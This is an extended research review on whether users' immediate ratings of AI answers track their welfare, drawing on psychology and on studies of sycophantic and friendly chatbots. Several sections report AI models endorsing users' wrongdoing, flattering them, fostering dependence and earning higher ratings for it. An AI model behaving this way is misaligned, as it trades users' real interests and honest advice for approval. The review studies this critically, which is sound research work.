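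People sometimes overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings and sometimes underestimate it. *Impact bias or underestimation* offers an explanation for both errors. People imagining an event pay more attention to specifics such as its size than people living through it, so they can expect too much from a large gain and too little from a small one. Some of the apparent error comes from how the questions are worded. When researchers ask how people will feel in general, most participants predict how they will feel while thinking about the event, and clearer wording reduces the overestimation.

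This leaves raters better placed than the bleakest summaries of the research suggest. They know that bankruptcy would be bad, and they can probably tell that seventy-hour weeks would be tiring if someone mentions the hours. But they are likely to misjudge how much happier the café would make her than the job after the novelty wears off, and the choice between the two replies depends on that comparison. Experience may not teach them much either, because people tend to remember their old predictions as closer to what they later felt than they were.

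### Remembering how it felt

Once the café has been open for two years, its owner can judge it without having to predict anything, but must rely on memory, which can also be wrong. In the cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, most people chose to repeat the longer and more painful trial. Something similar happens in hospitals.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, followed 154 people through a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful at the time. The patients reported their pain every minute and later judged their total pain. The procedures lasted from four minutes to more than an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad. As with the cold water, their judgements depended mostly on the pain at its worst moment and at the end, measured here over the last three minutes. Psychologists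 call this the peak-end rule, and they call the failure to count how long the pain lasted "duration neglect".

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others) and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

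The extra minutes made these patients slightly worse off if welfare is the sum of every moment, which is the opposite of what their ratings suggested. But the extra minutes may have helped some of them if welfare includes health, because a return visit may find a cancer early.

The café owner's memory could mislead her in a similar way if a study asked her for a single rating after two years. If the survey arrives the week a newspaper praises her cakes, she may give too little weight to eighteen tiring months. If it arrives the day she closes the café for good, she may forget that she enjoyed most of her time running it. Her later rating will include information that no early rating could, especially about money, but it won't be a neutral record of how the two years felt.

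### More use, less value

People can also change their minds even when their information, predictions and memories stay the same. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week and then let them choose again when the snack arrived. Far more picked something unhealthy when they were about to eat it.

Economists call this present bias. A common way to write it is:

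U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...)

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gets in later periods. The number δ represents ordinary patience, while β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything later than now. As an invented example, suppose that, compared with the frank reply, the encouraging reply gives the person asking about the café 6 more units of pleasure as she reads it but leaves her 10 units worse off later. Let β be 0.5 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. When she chooses on the spot, encouragement is worth 6 - 0.5 × 10 = 1, so she picks it. If she had chosen a week earlier, both the pleasure and the harm would have been in the future, and encouragement would have been worth 0.5 × (6 - 10) = -2, so she would have asked for the frank reply. This kind of reversal is one reason some researchers want to ask raters about their long-term goals.

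Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what can happen when people act against their considered preferences and a company tries to serve them by watching what they do. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

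In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, on a platform. Two selves share control over whether she continues. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. If the item appeals to that self, with probability p, she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

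A visit then has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user sees 1/(1 - q) items on average and gains v - W from each. After that she gets nothing from the items but may be unable to stop. This second phase lasts p/(1 - p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So:

expected items = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

expected value = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

The term containing p adds to the number of items and subtracts from the value. The reflective self can foresee all this and stays away if the expected value of a visit is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

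| Chance p that an item hooks the impulsive self | Expected items per visit | Expected value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that measured only visit length would think it was steadily improving until the user suddenly quit. It would choose p = 5/6, where visits are longest but worth nothing to her.

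The company also couldn't find its mistake by studying the length of visits more closely. Suppose it had improved the content instead, so that p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.875. The user would again see 8 items per visit on average, but a visit would be worth 8 units to her rather than 2. In both cases, the company's records would show the same increase from 5 items to 8.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat everything tempting as bad, because content that appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.4, the value of a visit would rise from 5 to 6. Past some point the extra enjoyment no longer makes up for the extra time, but a platform could do quite a lot of good before reaching that point.

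The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on people, although it mentions experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that matter. Anyone who thinks spontaneity has value of its own, as Infante and colleagues suggested in Joe's case, would want to give the impulsive self's preferences some weight too.

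A company that counted messages or return visits to a chat assistant as signs of satisfaction would face the same ambiguity as one that measured video viewing. A user might send forty messages because the assistant is helping her build a budget, or because she enjoys hearing about her future café and dislikes opening the spreadsheet. Ratings are a different kind of data that the model doesn't cover, but a thumbs up pressed while reading praise seems more likely to come from the impulsive self than an answer given the next morning.

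### Choices and predicted happiness usually agree

People's choices still have a good deal to do with what they think is good for them, as Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) found. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, they asked people both questions about pairs of hypothetical options. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed about six.

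Most of the time, people said they would choose the option they thought would make them happier. The exceptions were systematic, and people's answers about what else they expected from each option, including a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status, partly explained them. Someone who picks the option she expects to make her less happy for her children's sake hasn't obviously made a mistake, because on a desire theory of welfare she may have chosen what is best for her.

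This is evidence in favour of asking people what they would choose, but the study compares choices with *predicted* happiness. The same person gives both answers at about the same time, so if she overestimates what $60,000 a year would do for her, the error will appear in both and they will still agree. The choices were also hypothetical, which removes most of the temptation. Choosing between two jobs on a questionnaire is more like ordering next week's snack than like having it within reach. The task also differs from a rater's, which is to choose between texts rather than jobs.

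### When should a quick judgement be reliable?

Some parts of a single conversation about the café are much easier to rate than others. If the assistant suggests names, the asker can tell at once whether she likes one. She may stop liking it later, but she doesn't need to predict the distant future to know her own taste. If the assistant rewrites her letter to the landlord, she can probably judge the tone, because she has written letters before and knows how people responded. Quick ratings should work well for requests like these, where most of the benefit is in the answer itself or arrives soon, and where the rater has had plenty of practice.

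Practice also mattered in Hsee and Zhang's work. When they replaced sales of the poem book with the grade a professor gave it, students who saw one grade gave nearly the same answers as students who saw all of them. Students know from experience what a B feels like, but few people know what a 12% profit margin feels like, so a rater comparing two business plans is more likely to exaggerate the difference between them.

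Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for taking ratings at face value: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have stable views about it, and the rating form doesn't distort those views. Researchers can check stability by asking the same person again or by changing the wording. Shared understanding is harder to check, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" and one who always takes it to mean "informative" will both pass every test of consistency.

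The two-selves model adds that present bias can affect a quick judgement only if one answer is more pleasant to read than its rival and that pleasure leads to harm later. Present bias is therefore unlikely to affect how people rate a correct conversion from ounces to grams, but it could well affect how they rate praise for a business plan.

The decision whether to open the café at all meets almost none of these conditions. Most people face such a decision once or twice in their lives, so they have little practice. The consequences take years to appear, one reply is much nicer to read than the other, and two sensible raters could disagree about what a helpful answer would be.

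## Do people prefer AI answers that serve them worse?

Suppose someone quarrels with her flatmate and asks an AI system who was in the wrong. She is badly placed to rate the answer because she knows only her own side, hopes to hear that she was right, and won't find out for a while what happens to the friendship. If people sometimes prefer answers that serve them worse, we should expect to see it in cases like this.

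### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, measured sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts or the person's situation don't warrant. They gave 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice
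- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly, all of them posts where the forum had decided that the writer did
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

Another language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On the ordinary requests, human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

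Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Stanford's news report (2026) applies that figure to the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. The figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48 and 51. It can't be a ratio for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

In an example from The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

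The Reddit result is weaker evidence that models lean towards the user than it looks. The crowd had condemned the writer in every post, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The ordinary advice requests are better evidence, although the human replies were popular Reddit comments and answers from professional columnists, which may be blunter than most friends' advice. The models tested are also no longer new, and Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

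### What happens when people read the flattering reply?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. Each read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got a model that took their side about as often as commercial products do, and others got one that didn't.

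Afterwards, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far the sycophantic reply moved the average answer, compared with the other reply.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
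| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got the sycophantic reply also trusted its source more, by 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings are closer to a thumbs up on a single reply than to a side-by-side vote. Hsee and Zhang's explanation, that comparing options exaggerates small differences, therefore can't account for the higher ratings.

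Asking people whether a reply was fair might not help much either, because participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "honest". PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes other experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People in those experiments enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots mainly for the validation. Their attitudes became more extreme mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. If that holds up, a developer could keep some of the warmth and still present both sides.

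Ratings of a reply can also change without its influence changing. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had written the same text. People rated replies labeled as human about 0.64 points higher for quality, but the label had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

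### Were these people worse off?

The experiments show fairly convincingly that people gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologise. It takes several more steps to conclude that the replies served them worse.

In a single session, the participants reported what they intended to do, and the paper reports no follow-up. Some who felt vindicated may have apologised later, and some who promised to apologise may not have. The written messages are closer to behaviour, but writing a message in a study is still easier than sending one to a flatmate. Researchers can observe more than first intentions in trials lasting weeks, such as one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026).

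The study also had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones, and they found that participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement anyway. The paper describes sycophancy as reducing people's willingness to make amends, but the results fit equally well with criticism increasing it, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

The imagined quarrels came with an outside verdict that the person was in the wrong, but nobody knew who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some of these participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a model that talked them into apologising would have served them badly. Of the three experiments, the live chats have the most realistic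 setting but the weakest standard for judging which reply was better.

An apology may also do more for the person who receives it than for the person who makes it. Repairing a friendship probably helps both people in most cases, and it would count as a benefit to the user under an objective-list theory of welfare that includes friendship. But someone could lose a friend over a quarrel and be glad of it two years later. The experiments measured something that matters morally and often goes with the user's welfare, but they didn't measure that welfare directly.

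### Thumbs on real conversations

Experiments like these don't show whether people rate such replies highly when using a product for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone astray. In the café case, an assistant could distort her beliefs by confirming that the business can't fail. It could distort her values by declaring that a brave person would resign, when courage wasn't what she cared about. Or it could distort her actions by writing a resignation letter that she sends without thinking it over. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only the risk, not what the person went on to do.

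A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-point scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one step of every rating except "severe".

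Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

These conversations had no ratings, so Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which the user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of distortion.

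Timing could explain part of this difference. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of risky conversations rose over the same period. Risky conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. If all of them had come from the month with the highest approval, timing alone would put their approval rate about four points above the overall baseline. Sharma and colleagues checked that the pattern held across topics, but they describe comparing risky conversations with the overall approval rate, not with each month's rate.

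They also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, which is the comparison that would matter most. People who ask an assistant to settle a quarrel may simply give a thumbs-up more readily than people whose code won't run.

### Did approval change once people had acted?

Sharma and colleagues separately examined conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted or acted on the distortion. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant drafted, then came back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below the baseline for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but it stayed above the baseline where users had adopted a false belief.

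The lower figure doesn't quite show that people changed their minds after seeing the results, because nobody rated the same conversation before and after acting. The classifier also used regret as one of its signs, and if researchers select conversations partly because the user complained, they will find low ratings among them. The result does confirm that some people act on an assistant's words, regret it, and give low ratings when they return, but it doesn't measure what share of the people who acted regretted it.

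The false beliefs give more reason to doubt that later ratings will correct early ones. Most of these users still expressed the beliefs later, sometimes after ending relationships or losing money. Someone who believes that her colleagues are spying on her will still be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it, and would rate it highly in hindsight unless she found out that the belief was false.

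### Who leaves a thumb?

All the thumbs data share a selection problem, because people choose whether to click. Let s be the share of all users who were satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If everyone who clicks does so honestly, then:

share of thumbs that are up = as/(as + b(1 - s))

An approval rate close to the one in the Claude data is compatible with very different levels of satisfaction, as two invented cases show. In the first, half of all users are satisfied, and 4% of them click a thumb, compared with 1% of the dissatisfied. In the second, 90% are satisfied, and 1% of them click, compared with 2.25% of the dissatisfied. In both cases, 80% of the thumbs are up.

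Comparing risky conversations with the baseline avoids this problem only if the ratio of a to b is the same in both groups, and it may not be. Anthropic notes that people who give a thumbs up or down may not be representative, and that very helpful and very unhelpful conversations are probably over-represented. Pressing the button also shares the full conversation anonymously with the company, which someone asking about their troubled marriage might mind more than someone debugging a spreadsheet.

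The selection gets worse over time. In another invented example, 1,000 people send a message the assistant wrote for them. That day, 100 of them rate it, 80 with a thumbs up and 20 with a thumbs down. Within a month, 300 people regret sending the message, but only six go back to the old conversation to press thumbs down. Approval falls from 80% to about 75%, even though 30% of the users regret sending the message. The other 294 might complain to a friend, open a new conversation, or stop using the product, but none of that would show up in the ratings.

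### Does a reward model share the preference?

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used in training Claude. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a bad answer, for example by asking the assistant to decide something for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported the distortion. The researchers then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large pools of candidates. If the reward model favoured distorting replies, they should have been picked more often as the pool grew.

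The share of distorting replies changed little as the pool grew. This is a better result than the thumbs data suggested, perhaps because the developers had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. But the reward model also did little to steer the assistant away from distorting replies. OpenAI had a worse result in April 2025, when it used thumbs data directly in training GPT-4o.

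One published example makes it less clear that the reward model was wrong. A user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten by one, can't concentrate, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat, take ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The classifier counted the first reply as supporting distortion and the second as avoiding it. The reward model gave the first 0.838 and the second -0.139. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

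People might well be right to prefer answers that tell them what to do. A tired, hungry person who asks an AI to decide on lunch could be better off if it does. Sharma and colleagues admit that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and that the classifier sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because one of them included a phrase such as "but you know best". The evidence that people like answers with "disempowerment potential" is therefore partly evidence that they like clear instructions, which are often good for them.

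### When people who give advice prefer the AI

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people who struggle with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated human comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, and they didn't know where each reply came from. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be.

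The raters ranked both AI models above the best human comments, and by an even wider margin when asked which reply was likely to bring the most long-term benefit. So AI advice that is pleasant to read isn't necessarily bad advice, at least in the eyes of people with relevant experience. But the raters were predicting the long-term benefit, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined.

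The two AI models are awkward to rank by ratings because the experts scored GPT-4o above GPT-5 on almost everything, including warmth and effectiveness, but found GPT-5 slightly less focused on pleasing the person. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the replies. Revised human comments then came first when raters chose the best overall, while revised GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. Asking about the long run can evidently change which replies the same kind of rater prefers.

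Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 undergraduates about the kind of AI adviser they would want. Many preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like character or an ordinary chatbot rather than a coach-like one, although the structured guidance that the experts ranked highly is closer to a coach's. The survey was exploratory and concerned different people and a different question, so it is only weak evidence that users and experts want different things.

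### What separates the good cases from the bad?

On some tasks, raters prefer answers that are also more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for summaries and other responses based only on a supplied text. The InstructGPT models, which contractors preferred to GPT-3, made up information about half as often as GPT-3 did. The contractors could check the answers against the text. Programming is similar, because a user who asks for a script to sort a spreadsheet can run it before rating it.

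A user who can't check an answer will make mistakes in rating it, but those mistakes needn't favour flattery. Someone who asks about the causes of a medieval war probably has no stake in the answer. Its length or confident tone may sway her, but she has no particular reason to reward an assistant for agreeing with her. Someone who asks about a quarrel with her flatmate can't check the answer either, but she hopes the assistant will take her side. Most people in her position hope for the same, so their mistakes favour agreement instead of averaging out.

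This also helps reconcile the two studies of Reddit advice. People who post on r/getdisciplined have already decided they want to change, so an encouraging reply can also be useful. People who ask whether they were in the wrong may need an answer they would rather not hear. The same person can move between these situations within a single conversation. If the café asker wants help sticking to a savings plan, an encouraging answer is also good advice. If she then asks whether her savings are enough to open on, she may need to hear that they aren't, even though she hopes they are.

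## How do people fare after weeks with the AI they rate highly?

Someone thinking of opening a café might consult an assistant every few days for months, with questions about the lease, her nerves or her spouse's doubts. By then, her rating of the first conversation may be a poor guide even to how much she likes the assistant, let alone to what it has done for her. A few research teams have followed people through days or weeks of repeated use. In most of these trials, the researchers randomly assigned people to different AI systems, collected ratings along the way, and compared the groups at the end.

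### Warmth wears off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people respond over time to an AI that behaves like a friend. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, which they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote a reply. They trained the vector on pairs of friendly and formal replies until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the formal one more likely. They changed the dose by multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number. At high doses the model joked, talked about itself and claimed to have feelings.

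A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants might have overridden it by asking for a different manner. In simulated tests, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale but hardly changed the steered model.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers also randomly assigned them to either discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debate UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was from 0 to 100.

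After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Part of this narrowing was habituation, the weakening of a response as its cause becomes familiar. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points in all. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the formal versions more engaging over time, with ratings rising by 0.19 points per conversation.

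A developer who compared the two kinds of model after one conversation would have picked the one that people found more engaging a month later, but would have expected nearly three times its actual advantage. Ratings peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and were lower for the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

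By contrast, people rated the friendly and formal versions almost equally helpful, with a stable difference of 0.2 points over the month. A developer choosing by engagement ratings would have picked a friendly model, but would have had no reason to prefer either version based on helpfulness.

### Liking and wanting

People can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less, as many smokers would recognise. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but addiction can separate them.

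Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting by asking people each Friday how far they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was about 6 points higher for the friendly versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster for the friendly versions. But people's sense that the AI understood them fell in every group, and faster with the friendly versions. By the end, people who had used a friendly version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

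Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access altogether, so it may reflect the farewell more than a steadily growing attachment. The researchers also told everyone that the servers would shut down and let them choose between taking time to say goodbye to the AI and finishing at once for the same pay. About 44% said goodbye, with no clear overall difference between the friendly and formal versions.

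To see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals, Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell. Both rose for 45%. Another 23% liked the model less over time but wanted it more, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. Friendly models produced this pattern in roughly one extra person in every 23. The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the sorting used only the direction of change. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly in the last week would count.

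After a month, people with the friendlier AI were about as well off, on average, as people with the formal one. Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between the friendly and formal versions was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (-0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are narrow, so a large average benefit or harm from this amount of use is unlikely.

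The friendly versions did leave people in a better mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, although this advantage also shrank. A hedonist would count this better mood as a small benefit even if nothing else improved. The early ratings correctly reflected how pleasant the conversations were, and would have misled only someone who took them as a sign that the friendly versions were improving people's emotional or social health.

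The kind of conversation that people initially liked more was followed by slightly worse emotional health. After the first conversation, people who had discussed personal matters rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who had debated policy. A month later, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of the policy group. Helpfulness ratings again differed from the initial ratings, because over the month people rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

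Talking about personal problems didn't necessarily do harm. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which people had only one conversation. Compared with that group, people who spent the month discussing personal matters had much the same emotional health, while the policy debaters did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the personal conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

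### Agreement keeps its appeal

Making Kirk's model friendlier also made it agree with users more often, but a formal assistant can be sycophantic too. To study the effects of weeks of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly divided 1,364 US adults into four groups. Three groups had twelve conversations over three weeks, each with a different version of GPT-4o: sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The fourth group had no assigned AI.

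Participants chose from topics in which someone was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass through the model removed any leftover praise. This neutral group makes the results easier to interpret than those of the single-conversation experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared endorsement with disapproval.

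People given the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than people in the other two AI groups did. They also felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to act on the AI's advice. These differences persisted over the three weeks. People also felt increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, although neither version remembered earlier conversations.

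Twelve conversations may be too few for much habituation. An 11-point advantage that shrank at the rate seen in the Kirk trial would still be about 7 points at the twelfth conversation. The two qualities may also differ more fundamentally, because people can tire of a joke or a claim to have feelings by the tenth time, while each new quarrel gives them another reason to want to hear that they were right. The trials don't test this explanation.

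After three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Friends who listen reasonably well may seem less impressive to people who have grown used to an AI that always makes them feel understood.

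Another possible explanation is that the AI turned people against their friends by taking their side in quarrels. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in how much people blamed the other person after one conversation with the sycophantic version. It is unclear whether that remains true after twelve conversations.

The result on social satisfaction is worth following up but too weak to settle much. The researchers planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The sycophantic version had no detectable effect on two of their main measures: how well people felt other humans understood them, and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction is also small, and because both groups used AI, it doesn't show whether either would have been happier without it.

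If this result holds up, waiting longer before asking people for ratings would not reliably fix the problem with hasty ones. In the Kirk trial, a developer who waited a month would have learned that the advantage of friendliness was much smaller than it had seemed, but in this one, a developer who asked again about helpfulness after three weeks would still have chosen the sycophantic version. People can remain pleased with an assistant while it affects another part of their lives, such as by making dinner with friends a little less enjoyable, especially if they have no reason to connect the two.

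Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 500 other people to try all three versions, unlabeled, for three turns each and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have won if all were equally popular. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the rest to say it gave the most useful advice.

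This is close to an ordinary side-by-side rating, and it favours the version associated with lower social satisfaction in the longer trial. But the two studies had different participants, so we can't tell whether satisfaction suffers among the people who would choose the sycophantic version or mostly among those who would choose something else.

### Advice that people follow

An assistant can also affect people's lives by changing what they do after the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes, and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

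At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the stakes were high, people reported following the advice in more than 60% of cases. Some may have said so to please the researchers, or remembered following more advice than they did. Even so, the answers suggest that a single conversation can influence what people do.

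Discussing a problem with the AI had no lasting effect on people's well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

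So the immediate change in how people felt was a poor guide to how the two kinds of conversation compared later. A conversation about debt might well spoil someone's evening without making the next month any worse. Developers who judged both kinds by people's mood straight afterwards would have favoured conversations about hobbies, and the follow-up results would not have supported that choice.

This trial also comes closer than the others to testing whether quick ratings predict anything later. After the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to other people, and whether they intended to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues used all six ratings together to predict who would later report following the advice.

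People's intention to follow the advice was by far the strongest predictor of whether they did. In the fitted model, one extra point of intention nearly doubled the odds of following it. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. Their ratings of how valuable the advice was to them did not detectably improve the prediction.

Despite that last result, people who valued the advice may still have been more likely to follow it. Someone who thinks advice is valuable will usually intend to follow it, so her rating of its value may add little to a model that already includes her intention. Together, the six ratings predicted behaviour much better than measures of how sycophantic the AI was and how actively the person took part in the conversation. So first-session ratings contained information, at least about what people would say they had done.

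People who followed the advice improved more in well-being than those who didn't, but the advice itself may not be the reason. The difference was similar, if anything larger, among people who followed advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any plan may be good for people. Or some participants may already have been ready to change something in their lives, which made them more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

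### Getting used to a chatbot

Developers increasingly let assistants remember personal details, partly in the hope of making their advice more useful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this by asking people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them beyond the current conversation. Another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

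Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence rose day by day, as did people's sense of closeness to it. But they rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation can't explain the trend, though getting used to the chatbot might. At the end, the groups didn't differ detectably in how much they regretted the decisions they made or the information they shared during the study.

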